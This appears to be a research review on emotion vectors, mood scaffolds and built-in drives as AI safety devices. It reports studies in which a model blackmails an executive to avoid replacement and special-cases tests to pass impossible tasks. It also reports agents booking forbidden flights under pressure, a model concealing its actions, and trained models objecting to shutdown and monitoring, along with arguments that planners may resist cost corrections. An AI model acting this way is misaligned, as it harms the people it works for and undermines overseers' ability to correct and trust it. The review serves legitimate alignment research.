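Suppose the agent scores a safe action at 3 and a risky one at 0, and picks each with probability proportional to exp(score/T). It takes the risky action 5% of the time before the failures and 31% of the time after them. After ten steps without another failure, the rate is still 13%, so the agent could carry the effects of one frustrating task into the next.

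With a weight of −2, the formula would make the agent extremely cautious at the same level of tension, instead of bolder. Sharma's controller also makes its chatbot more cautious, by lowering the temperature as arousal rises. Litchiowong allows training to adjust the weights, so a developer who starts with a cautious setting should check that it is still cautious after training.

Litchiowong also states that the decay guarantees a bounded mood, but this is true only if the output of g is bounded. In this example, tension stays between −1 and 1 if g does, but if g can output 1,000, tension can climb toward 1,000 and the agent will act almost at random. Limiting the output of g would easily fix this. The paper is a proposal without results, but Litchiowong plans to compare the agent with one that has no mood and to switch off each component in turn.

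### Finding emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotions that a model had learned by itself. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, each about a character experiencing that emotion. They ran the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity, a long list of numbers for each token.

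For each emotion, they averaged this activity over all its stories, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then subtracted the average across emotions:

emotion vector = average activity for this emotion − average activity across all emotions

The subtraction removes what all the stories have in common. The researchers also removed the main patterns of activity in emotionally neutral text, so the vectors would contain fewer irrelevant features.

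Researchers can use such a vector to measure how strongly an emotion is active. They can also *steer* the model by adding the vector to its activity, as Lu and colleagues did with self-preservation.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking Tylenol, a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose became more dangerous, although only a number in the message changed. The vectors differ mainly along two axes. The first accounts for 26% of the variation and correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of valence. The second accounts for 15% and correlates at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, because they would expect a much simpler analysis of the stories to show a similar structure.

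Many emotion scaffolds store valence and arousal. *Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) derives a similar pair of dimensions from 211,225 labelled texts and reports that they can steer several behaviors. A scaffold's two mood variables may therefore correspond to dimensions that already affect the model's behavior.

To test whether the vectors affect preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between every pair of 64 activities, with each pair presented in both orders. From these choices, they calculated Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

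They then steered the model while it read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, it would now choose the steered one 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% of the time with the "hostile" vector. Because the steering acted only on the words describing the activity, it may have made the activity seem more pleasant without putting the model in anything like a good mood.

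### Blackmail and cheating

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study, describes two tests that involve actions. In the first, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from emails that another AI system will replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of these scenarios. The released version rarely does this.

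Steering with the "desperate" vector increased blackmail, and steering with "calm" reduced it. The other emotions had less predictable effects. Moderate steering toward anger increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model revealed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, as if the model hesitated less.

The second test used programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one, Claude had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. It noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that worked only for such lists. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating and subsided once the tests passed.

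Steering with "desperate" increased cheating, and steering with "calm" reduced it. Some secondary accounts give a rise from about 5% to 70%, but Anthropic's summary doesn't include these figures.

When the researchers subtracted the "calm" vector, the cheating came with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the model's written reasoning was composed and methodical, with no sign of desperation. A scaffold's mood log could mislead in the same way, which is one reason to consider monitoring the vectors directly.

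*Gemotions* repeated the blackmail test on Google's open model Gemma4-31B, with 100 runs per condition:

| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Calm added | 82% |
| None | 86% |
| Desperate added | 89% |
| Calm subtracted | 91% |

The order fits Anthropic's results, but the evidence is weak. If steering had no effect, a gap as large as the one between the top and bottom rows would occur about 6% of the time. Also, Gemma chose blackmail so often without steering that there was little room for an increase.

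Making an agent cheerful is not a reliable solution either. *The Geometry of Yes* notes that Sofroniew and colleagues linked "loving", "happy" and "calm" to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, positive emotion vectors increased destructive actions, while negative ones made the model more likely to stop and think. A permanently calm mood might therefore reduce blackmail but lead to more flattery or careless deletion of files.

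### How a stored mood might use the vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's emotion vectors mostly follow the emotion that matters for the current or upcoming text, even if it belongs to a character in a story. They didn't find a lasting mood in Claude's activity, but the model can still use earlier emotional text. In one test, a user described the same anniversary party after saying that the marriage had been going either well or badly. The "happy" vector was more active just before the reply when the user had said the marriage was going well.

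A scaffold could make a mood persist by adding a stored line such as "mood: desperate" to every prompt. The line would probably activate the "desperate" vector each time, so the mood would last as long as the line stayed in the database, even if nothing in the model's activity lasts between calls. This is an inference, because these studies didn't measure the vectors in an agent with a stored mood.

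Anthropic observed that, deep into a coding session, the "desperate" vector activated when Claude noticed how quickly it was using up its token budget. An energy meter that appears in every prompt might have a similar effect throughout a run, even if the scaffold never mentions emotions.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) criticizes the term "functional emotions" partly because Claude's emotion representations change its output without reorganizing attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in animals. But a scaffold can add some of this reorganization, as Mikeda and Goertzel's six modulators are meant to do. The representations and scaffold together might therefore work more like an animal emotion than the representations do alone.

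Researchers could test the inference by giving an agent programming tasks in which it can cheat, with one of three lines in the prompt: "mood: desperate", "mood: calm" or a meaningless label such as "state: K7". A fourth version would keep "mood: desperate" but remove the "desperate" vector from the model's activity. Suppose the agent cheats in 20% of runs with the meaningless label, 50% with the desperate mood and 25% when the vector is removed. Then 25 of the 30 extra percentage points would depend on the vector. Researchers could also remove a random direction of the same size to check whether the drop in cheating came from general damage to the model.

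Researchers would need a separate test to find out what makes an emotion state persist. They could let agents with and without a stored mood fail several times, then delete the failures from the conversation history. If the "desperate" vector stayed active only in the agents with a stored mood, the scaffold would be keeping it active.

Developers can also induce an emotion state without describing it in the prompt. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) describes an "emotion overlay" that adds an emotion direction to every token at one layer of a model. A drive module like this doesn't depend on how the model interprets a sentence, but someone reading the prompt would see no sign of it.

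### Pain and pleasure in a number game

A prompt can go further and state that an action will hurt. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, had nine language models choose 1, 2 or 3 to earn that many points. Every model chose 3 in all 50 runs of this basic version. The researchers then added to the prompt that choosing 3 would cause "a momentary feeling of pain", rated from 1 to 10.

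Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose the option with more points when the pain attached to it was mild, and gave up points when the pain was severe. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even mild pain. In another version of the test, the models could give up a point for pleasure. GPT-4o did so when the pleasure was intense enough, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet always chose the points.

Claude 3 Opus refused to play in 78% of runs when the pain was described as "extremely intense" but, strangely, in only 8% when it was described as "excruciating".

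One sentence about pain can thus outweigh the goal stated in the prompt. But a developer who calls an action painful to discourage it can't assume that a higher pain rating will discourage it more. The effect also may not depend on pain at all, because the prompt introduces the pain with "However", which hints that the player should take it into account. Replacing "pain" with a made-up word would show how much of the effect comes from this hint. Keeling and colleagues don't treat the behavior as proof that the models feel anything.

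Gemma-2-9B almost never chose 3 when it came with pain. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) looked for the cause inside the model. They found a direction that perfectly separated the pain prompts from the pleasure prompts, and used it to steer the model. Before steering, the model's preference for 2 over 3 was equivalent to choosing 2 about 78% of the time. The strongest steering toward pleasure raised this to about 90%, and the strongest steering toward pain lowered it to 42%. Weak steering had almost no effect, and removing the direction lowered the figure only to 75%.

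Oddly, pushing the model toward pain made it more likely to choose 3, the painful option. This may be because the direction partly records which number the prompt singles out, since every pain prompt attached the feeling to 3 and every pleasure prompt attached it to 2. Attaching each feeling to each number equally often would separate the effect of the feeling from that of the number. Bianco and Shiller also examined only the first 16 of the model's 42 layers, so they may have missed where most of the decision happens.

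### Models trained to claim feelings

*Consciousness Cluster* tested what happens when a model claims to have feelings in general. The study trained GPT-4.1 on 600 short examples to say that it is conscious and has emotions while still identifying as an AI, then asked it about 20 topics that weren't in the training data.

The trained model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down and objected to people monitoring its reasoning. It also expressed a desire for persistent memory and more autonomy. When a simulated colleague invited it to contribute to a proposal for monitoring AI reasoning, it sometimes added limits on the monitoring. It didn't hide these changes, and the researchers didn't see it sabotage its tasks. Two open models shifted in the same directions, but less strongly.

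An untrained GPT-4.1 generally shifted much further when the prompt told it to act as if it were conscious. This matters for scaffolds because most give a model its emotions through a prompt. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, simulated cortisol triggers a line about guilt that is meant to make an agent behave better. If that line also leads the model to treat itself as conscious, it might cause unintended objections to shutdown. Researchers could check this by asking the same 20 sets of questions with and without the guilt line.

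A commenter on *Consciousness Cluster* argues that the training created no new values. GPT-4.1 may already have believed that a conscious AI deserves autonomy and privacy, and it now considers itself conscious. This seems plausible, and the commenter suggests testing it by asking the original model what would be good for a conscious AI. If the explanation is right, a developer can trigger the whole group of preferences by changing one belief, which may be easier to do by accident than teaching new values.

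Most of this evidence concerns what models say about their preferences. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) examines how models behave in conversation after training on text about autonomy, inner perception and self-preservation. Its measures include how accurate the models are when a user disagrees and how readily they change their answers. These measures didn't rise and fall together, and how they changed depended on the base model. The same emotional self-description could therefore make one agent more compliant but not another.

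### Pressure as the cause

Agents may also break rules because of their situation, even without an emotion. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), Jiang and Tang define "agentic pressure" as the tension that builds when an agent can no longer reach its goal while following the rules. They treat it as a property of the agent's circumstances and explicitly not as a psychological state. It can come from a shortage of time or money, failing tools, or a user who insists the task is urgent.

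In one example, an agent must get a traveller to Tokyo by 09:00 without flying. It searches the trains, tries alternatives and confirms that the fastest option arrives five hours late. It then reasons that the user's arrival must come first and decides to book a flight "as an exception". In a version without the urgency, the agent apologizes and reports that there is no permitted route.

Jiang and Tang measured the share of rules that agents followed under low and high pressure. They also tested "pressure isolation", in which the part of the agent that makes plans doesn't see the urgent messages and repeated failures:

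| Model | Low pressure | High pressure | Drop | Drop with isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 0.545 | 0.166 | 0.146 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.692 | 0.468 | 0.224 | 0.125 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.458 | 0.328 | 0.130 | 0.047 |

Perceived pressure seems to matter, but much of the drop in rule-following must have another cause, perhaps including the difficulty of the tasks. Their conclusion that agents break rules because they perceive pressure, and not because the task is complex, is therefore too strong. Isolation removed 44% of the drop for Gemini but only 12% for GPT-4o. For Qwen, the drop shrank partly because isolation also made it follow fewer rules under low pressure. Under high pressure, its score rose only from 0.328 to 0.354.

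Neither repeating the rules more prominently nor asking the agent to criticize its own plan did much to reduce the drop. With self-criticism, GPT-4o's drop was slightly larger, at 0.180. Jiang and Tang take this as confirmation that better reasoning produces better excuses, but the 0.014 difference is too small to support that by itself.

For a survival budget, isolation would mean enforcing the balance in code without showing it to the planning model. The agent would have less reason to panic, but it would also be worse at saving money.

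Pressure and emotion may be compatible explanations. An impossible deadline could activate the "desperate" vector, which could then make cheating more likely. Jiang and Tang didn't measure the models' internal activity, so their results don't show whether this happens. Steering shows that changing the vector can change behavior while the situation stays the same, so pressure alone can't explain the steering results. Pressure could still affect behavior partly in ways that don't involve the vector.

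### Emotions or situations

Peiris questions whether the vectors represent emotions at all. Stories about desperate people are also stories about people with few options left, so the "desperate" vector may partly represent having few options. On this account, the model learned how people act in such situations, and the emotion is only the researchers' name for the pattern.

Some of the evidence fits this well. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, "paranoia" and "perfectionist" both made the model more careful. Paranoia is an emotion and perfectionism is a personality trait, but both go with situations that call for caution.

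Peiris also points to a task in which the model was asked to prove an unprovable statement. The "desperate" vector became more active during honest attempts and less active once the model settled on a trick. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it presented a false proof. Peiris finds it hard to explain satisfaction with a wrong answer as an emotion. But people are often satisfied with wrong answers, so this example doesn't favor either account.

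Peiris suggests telling the accounts apart by looking at episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it had done. Anthropic analyzed these episodes with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into many separate features, and found features for concealment and avoiding suspicion. It didn't report the activity of the emotion vectors in these episodes. If that activity was flat while the concealment features were active, a mood variable that worked through the emotion vectors would probably have little influence on concealment.

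Varying the mood and the situation separately would be more useful to developers of drive modules. An agent could face either an achievable or an impossible deadline, with either "mood: calm" or "mood: desperate" in its prompt. If the deadline explained nearly all the difference in how often the agent took shortcuts, a calming mood module would be a poor safeguard. Developers would then do better to give the agent an approved way to report that a task is impossible, which sharply reduced shortcuts in the office tasks of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues.

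## Drives proposed as safety devices

A calming mood is a mild example of a drive meant to make an agent safer. Some researchers would go much further and give agents fear, guilt, empathy or a mother's care for her child. They hope an agent that wants to avoid harm will behave well even in situations its developers did not foresee.

### A cost module that learning cannot change

The most detailed proposal comes from LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, designed an agent around a world model, a network that predicts how the agent's surroundings will respond to its actions. A second module calculates a cost, which LeCun describes as the agent's level of discomfort. The agent's overall aim is to keep this number low:

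C(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ × ICᵢ(s) + Σⱼ vⱼ × TCⱼ(s)

Here s is a current or predicted state of the world. The intrinsic costs ICᵢ are the built-in drives, which developers write and learning can't change. For a robot, LeCun suggests pain from excessive force, hunger when the battery is low and fear of extreme heat, along with pleasure in human company, praise and other people's joy. The trainable costs TCⱼ make up the critic, a network that learns from experience. Another module, the configurator, sets the weights uᵢ and vⱼ to focus the agent on its current task.

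The agent plans as follows:

1. It estimates the current state of the world.
2. It proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. The cost module scores each predicted state, and the agent adds up the scores.
5. The agent adjusts the sequence to lower the total, repeating steps 3 and 4 until it finds a good plan.
6. It carries out the first action or first few actions, observes the result and plans again.

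Running the world model far into the future is slow, so the critic learns to estimate later costs directly. The agent's memory stores past states and the intrinsic costs that followed them. Training reduces the squared error (IC(s_{t+δ}) − TC(s_t))², where IC is the intrinsic cost, TC is the critic's estimate, and δ is how far ahead the critic predicts. If a robot's battery has often run low after trips upstairs, the critic will predict a high cost when the robot is at the bottom of the stairs. LeCun compares the intrinsic costs to immediate feelings such as pain, and the critic's forecasts to fear and elation. He expects such machines to "inevitably possess the equivalent of emotions".

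In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called for AI that is controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning can cover only a tiny share of the situations a language model will meet. LeCun's agent would check each plan against its cost functions before acting, even in situations not covered in training.

### Where the guardrails give way

A task can still outweigh a fixed drive, because the formula adds their costs together, as Mikeda and Goertzel's scoring rule does. Suppose a kitchen robot is slicing bread when a child walks up. Continuing to slice has a danger cost of 1 and a task cost of 0, while stopping has a danger cost of 0 and a task cost of 0.6. With both weights at 1, the robot stops. If the configurator doubles the task's weight because dinner is late, stopping costs 1.2 and slicing still costs 1, so the robot keeps slicing. LeCun warns that adjusting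 the intrinsic weights too much could make safety guardrails hard to control, but in this example only the weight on the learned task cost changed.

LeCun later described guardrails more strictly in an August 2025 LinkedIn post. He proposed hardwiring AI systems so that they can only pursue objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. The two main guardrails were submission to humans and empathy, and he added simpler ones such as not running people over. If the kitchen robot rejected every plan with a danger cost above 0.1, it could not choose one of those plans to avoid serving dinner late. It would still need the world model to predict the danger correctly, and a safe default for when no plan passes.

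The 2022 design also has a fast mode, in which the agent skips planning and picks an action directly from what it perceives, without using the world model or the cost. The agent learns these fast actions by imitating its own earlier plans, so they reflect the guardrails in familiar situations. A robot that had practised slicing only in empty kitchens might not stop for a child. That would be goal misgeneralization, even though the agent's drives were correct. Checking fast actions against the guardrails too would make this failure less likely.

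### What LeCun's company has published

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that the company has $1.03 billion in funding. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun founded it to build world models because he considers large language models a dead end.

AMI's public work seems to focus much more on how agents predict the world than on what they should want. Tech Times reports on preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 about JEPA, his method for predicting abstract features of a scene instead of every pixel. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, quotes an AMI vice president who said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase" and wasn't discussing product plans.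 There is no sign so far that AMI has published an intrinsic cost that outsiders could test.

### Hunger, pain and curiosity

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, argues that the missing cost function is the hardest part of the plan. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) starts with three of LeCun's suggested drives. An agent that dislikes hunger has a reason to make sure it can recharge without asking permission. One that dislikes pain has a reason to control anyone who might cause it, and a curious one has a reason to seek out new things whether or not its owner approves. These are further examples of instrumental convergence, with drives as the goals.

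Byrnes thinks removing hunger, pain and curiosity wouldn't be enough. Curiosity may be essential for the agent to learn, and ordinary goals such as designing a better solar cell create similar incentives. Treating the agent well wouldn't be enough either. People with these three drives can make lovely colleagues, but they usually have kindness too. Sociopaths have the same drives without the kindness, and may cooperate only while it benefits them.

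The design's safety therefore depends on the drives for kindness, which LeCun describes in a few phrases about company, praise, joy and pain.

### Scoring kindness

Byrnes tries to turn those phrases into something developers could build. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and answer five questions about each moment on a scale of 1 to 10. Developers would train a network to predict the combined score, then freeze it and put it in the intrinsic cost module.

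Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin, so that they thank it constantly. The table gives this scene the scores he suggests, next to invented scores for an ordinary evening, with every question counting equally:

| Question | Heroin ward | Ordinary evening |
|---|---|---|
| Am I interacting with humans? | 10 | 8 |
| Are nearby humans experiencing joy? | 10 | 6 |
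| Am I in the company of humans? | 10 | 10 |
| Is a human praising me? | 10 | 2 |
| Is a human in pain? (subtracted) | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **40** | **24** |

The score gives the AI no reason to avoid building the ward, so the developers would have to rely on the AI never seriously considering it. Byrnes doesn't claim that the AI would necessarily build the ward, since a person can know that heroin feels good and still not want to try it.

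The score has another loophole because it counts only the pain that the agent perceives. An agent can reduce the pain it perceives by treating an injured person or by leaving the room. A commenter on Byrnes's post makes a similar point about an AI that arranges for harm to happen out of its sight.

LeCun might write better questions than these, and Byrnes agrees that they are easy to improve on. But he says that nobody, himself included, has a version that gives strong reason to expect a safe agent.

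### A critic that likes the wrong plan

Even with good questions, the frozen network has to correctly score scenes unlike any that people labelled, and the critic has to correctly predict costs for plans unlike any the agent has tried.

The agent's own search makes both problems worse. Byrnes describes an AI that enjoys films of happy people and starts making its own. While adjusting the picture, it finds a strange texture that the frozen network scores higher than any real person's joy. It then has a reason to stop anyone from turning the film off.

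For example, suppose every available plan would really cost 10, and the critic's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the agent compares ten plans, the lowest estimate will be about 8.5. With a thousand plans it will be about 6.8, and with a million about 5.1. A more thorough search therefore finds plans that look better but aren't. If the critic badly underestimates the cost of a harmful plan, a thorough planner is more likely to find and choose it. Developers could reduce this effect by penalizing plans that are unlike past experience, but Byrnes points out that the obvious versions of this penalty would also stop the agent from learning or inventing anything new.

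A guardrail network can fail even if its weights are frozen, because the agent's learning can change what the network's inputs mean. Another commenter notes that LeCun's cost module reads the agent's internal representation of the world, not raw video. That representation keeps changing as the agent learns. If the guardrail reads a certain number as "person nearby", and later learning makes that number track moving furniture, the guardrail will fail. Byrnes raises this problem in reply and says he is confused about how the design would deal with it.

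### When developers want to change the costs

If developers find such a mistake, the agent may have a reason to stop them from fixing it. Like the agent that wanted 100 paperclips, it judges any change to its goals by the goals it has now.

Suppose a household robot expects costs of 100 a week, mostly from running low on battery. Its developers want to reduce the weight on battery charge so that it spends more time helping people. After the update, it would let its battery run lower, and its current cost function would score each week at 130. If the robot can block the update at a cost of 5, blocking it is the better plan by that function. LeCun says the intrinsic cost must not be open to learning or outside modification, to prevent drift toward bad behaviour. This would also protect a mistaken cost from correction. He may only mean that nothing should change it while the agent is running,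 which would let developers correct it between versions.

This argument fits LeCun's design better than it fits most trained agents, because LeCun's agent explicitly searches for the plan with the lowest cost, while most trained agents may have learned only habits. LeCun's agent would still have to understand the update and look far enough ahead to predict its consequences, so a planner that considered only the next ten seconds would not threaten its developers. The critic, however, is partly meant to extend the agent's foresight beyond that.

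In the comments, Byrnes says that LeCun's vague proposal would "almost definitely" produce AIs that want to kill people. His argument supports his more modest claim that the paper gives no good reason to expect the agent to be kind or controllable, since fixing the drives in place helps only if they are the right drives. It doesn't justify "almost definitely", because nobody has built the agent or written its cost functions.

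LeCun doesn't seem to have replied to Byrnes directly. His closest answer is his general case for guardrails. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he compares future AI systems to research assistants who may be smarter than the people directing them, and says "we will still be their boss". This describes the relationship people want with AI, but it doesn't answer Byrnes's question about which cost functions would make a capable planner accept that relationship.

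### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes has spent years trying to find those costs in the human brain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains how he divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which is much like a neural network, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which gives the learning subsystem its goals and rewards. He guesses that the human equivalent of LeCun's intrinsic cost would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, but nobody knows what those lines are.

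*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) proposes starting with two human-like social drives. "Sympathy Reward" makes an agent feel good when someone it regards as a friend feels good. "Approval Reward" makes it feel good when that person feels good about the agent itself. Approval Reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other, according to *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (Byrnes, 2025). Humans also have reversed versions of both drives, which make them enjoy an enemy's suffering and pick fights, and Byrnes would leave these out.

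Sympathy alone leads to outcomes like keeping people on heroin, because an agent that maximizes other people's pleasure has no reason to respect how they want to live. A drive for approval is supposed to prevent this. In people, that drive develops into pride in being honest or helpful, even when nobody is watching. But it can also develop into flattery, since appearing honest earns as much approval as being honest and may be easier to learn.

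Byrnes therefore prefers to start from a dislike of being confused. A person who enjoys understanding things may come to admire others who do, and then take pride in being a truthful person. He hopes that an AI could acquire honesty in the same roundabout way. He also lists several ways in which it could fail:

- The agent might extend its sympathy to teddy bears, or withhold it from people.
- Human honesty may depend on some chance of getting caught, which a vastly more capable AI wouldn't face.
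- The wish to produce pleasure might gradually overpower the wish to be a good sort of agent.

Another difficulty is that an agent may eventually learn to exploit mistakes in its labels for good and bad if developers keep training it on them, but if they stop, the old labels may lose their meaning as the agent learns new concepts. Byrnes has no solution to this dilemma, which also applies to LeCun's frozen costs. His favourite plan is an honest, argumentative AI. He expects the plan to fail but thinks the alternatives are worse. His notes assume a grim scenario in which someone has already built a powerful brain-like AI. They contain no experiments, so they are best read as a list of problems that anyone designing a drive for kindness would have to solve.

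### Learned fear

Fear is easier to build than kindness because it only requires developers to recognize an accident after it happens. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) proposes fear as a remedy for forgetting. An agent that learns to avoid a cliff stops seeing the cliff in its recent experience. As its network trains on other things, it can repeatedly forget the danger, fall off again and relearn to avoid it. A larger penalty for falling doesn't help once the memory of the fall is gone.

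Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model F. After each catastrophe, the program stores the last few states before it as examples of danger. It stores the other states as examples of safety and never deletes the dangerous ones. F learns to tell the two apart and gives each new state a score from 0 to 1. The agent then trains its value estimates, Q, toward

y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ × F(s′)

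where r is the ordinary reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the next action and λ is the "fear factor". (The published formula leaves out discounting.) If an action offers a reward of 1, its later prospects are worth 5 and the fear score is 0.8, a fear factor of 0.5 reduces its value from 6 to 5.6. A factor of 10 would reduce it to −2.

They compared agents with and without fear in two simple tasks and three Atari games:

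| Task | Effect of adding fear |
|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker (stay high on a hill without falling off) | Agents stopped falling within 14 runs, while ordinary agents kept dying |
| Cart-Pole (balance a pole on a cart) | Far better performance |
| Asteroids | Higher score and fewer lost lives |
| Freeway (cross a busy road) | Learned to score, while the ordinary agent never did in the time allowed |
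| Seaquest (shoot fish and surface for air) | Higher score but about as many lost lives |

In the simple tasks, training more often on remembered catastrophes didn't help. This suggests that the agents benefited from the early warning and not just from extra training on the accidents. In Cart-Pole, a fear model that reacted only five moves before a fall was too late to keep the pole from falling, so Lipton and colleagues extended the window to 20 moves.

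In the game Seaquest, fear improved the agent's score but did not make it die less often. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a strategy that traded lives for points. A drive added for safety can therefore improve performance without reducing harm, so developers need to count accidents separately from the score.

### The price of caution

Lipton and colleagues also proved a limit on how much reward an agent can lose because of fear. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy without fear spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger zones, and F works perfectly. Fear penalties then reduce that policy's average reward by at most λε. The best policy under fear must do at least as well after penalties, and its ordinary reward is at least as high as its reward after penalties, because penalties never add anything. Its average ordinary reward is therefore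 at most λε below that of the best policy without fear.

With λ = 0.5 and 2% of time in danger zones, the loss is at most 0.01 per step. With λ = 40, the value used in Adventure Seeker, the same formula allows a loss of 0.8 out of a possible 1. This is only an upper limit, but it shows that the guarantee is weak for a very fearful agent whose work regularly involves danger. For example, a surgical robot that is afraid of every cut would avoid harming patients only by never operating.

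The fear score can also overstate danger. Lipton and colleagues trained F on equal numbers of dangerous and safe examples, although danger is rare. Suppose 1% of a delivery robot's time comes just before a crash, and the robot is as likely to be at a certain junction then as at any other time. The risk at the junction is the usual 1%, but a fear model trained on equal numbers would give it a score of 0.5. The robot might then take a long detour to avoid the junction. Developers can correct for this by adjusting the scores to match how rare crashes are.

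An agent has to learn this kind of fear from experience, and it can't learn from a disaster that nobody survives. Simulated accidents could provide the experience if the simulation is realistic enough.

The choice of which events to label as catastrophes also matters. In the Atari games, a catastrophe was the loss of the agent's own life. A developer who copied this rule and labelled every shutdown a catastrophe would train the agent to avoid the states that come before shutdown, perhaps including a human reaching for the switch. Labelling only harm to people as a catastrophe would avoid teaching the agent to fear shutdown.

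### Guilt that disables weapons

*An Ethical Adaptor* (2009), by Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam, describes a design for military robots that includes a guilt variable. After the robot attacks a target, the system compares the damage to civilians and their property with the damage it had predicted. Guilt rises if the harm is greater than predicted. As guilt passes successive thresholds, the robot loses access to more of its weapons, until it can't fire at all. Guilt can't fall during the mission, so the robot can't lower it to regain access to its weapons.

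In Arkin and Ulam's system, guilt removes actions from the robot's options instead of being weighed against the mission. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, by contrast, simulated guilt was a sentence in the prompt that the language model could ignore. The main advantage of Arkin and Ulam's version is that it works more like a circuit breaker than an emotion. But it acts only after the first harm, and it depends on an accurate damage report. If the robot estimated the damage itself and its planner valued keeping its weapons, the robot could keep them by underestimating civilian deaths, so an independent observer should supply the figure.

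Emotions can also be used to screen an agent's writing without giving the agent emotions of its own. *A Checks-and-Balances Framework for Context-Aware Ethical AI Alignment* (Chang, 2025) proposes a separate module that estimates the emotions in a language model's text and uses them to place the text on a scale, such as seven levels from despair to joy. An administrator decides which levels are acceptable. Another module challenges the verdict based on cultural context and can revise the text. This could catch an abusive reply, but it might approve a letter that sells a fraudulent investment in a cheerful tone.

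### Maternal instincts

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, brought the idea of built-in drives to a much wider audience at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas. He argued that people won't be able to keep a superintelligent AI submissive, because it will find ways round their controls. The only example he could think of where a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He therefore wanted developers to give AI "maternal instincts", but acknowledged that he didn't know how to do this technically.

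In a LinkedIn post responding to this speech, LeCun called Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own objective-driven AI. But LeCun's main guardrails include submission to humans, while a mother cares for her baby without obeying it. An AI with a mother's motives might therefore refuse a shutdown that it thought would leave people worse off.

Hinton sees an advantage in an AI that resists changes to its drives. In his view, a mother doesn't want to lose her love for her child, and a caring AI would likewise try to keep its instinct even if it could rewrite itself. The same resistance worries Byrnes. It protects people if the instinct is right, but it would also preserve an instinct that is slightly wrong, and the developers may not find out which they have built until they try to change it.

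Real parents are also only a partial model for AI. *What can we learn from parent-child alignment for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes parental love as evolution's solution to a special case of the alignment problem, but notes that many parents neglect or abuse their children. Parents also tend to favour their own children over others. An AI that regarded one company's customers as its children could treat other people harshly, much like the assistants that empowered a user at a bystander's expense.

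### Does empathy need vulnerability?

Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues argue in *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023) that an AI can't properly care about others if nothing can hurt it. Most work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognize emotions and respond suitably. In their view, a machine with only these skills resembles a sociopath, who understands other people's feelings without being moved by them. They propose giving AI something like a body, with needs it must meet, so that it can learn what harm is from its own case and then apply that understanding to others.

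An experiment in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), by Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man, a co-author of the 2023 paper, supports part of the argument. They trained simulated agents that had to keep their own energy near a target. The agents helped a partner only when its distress directly affected their own well-being; seeing its energy level wasn't enough.

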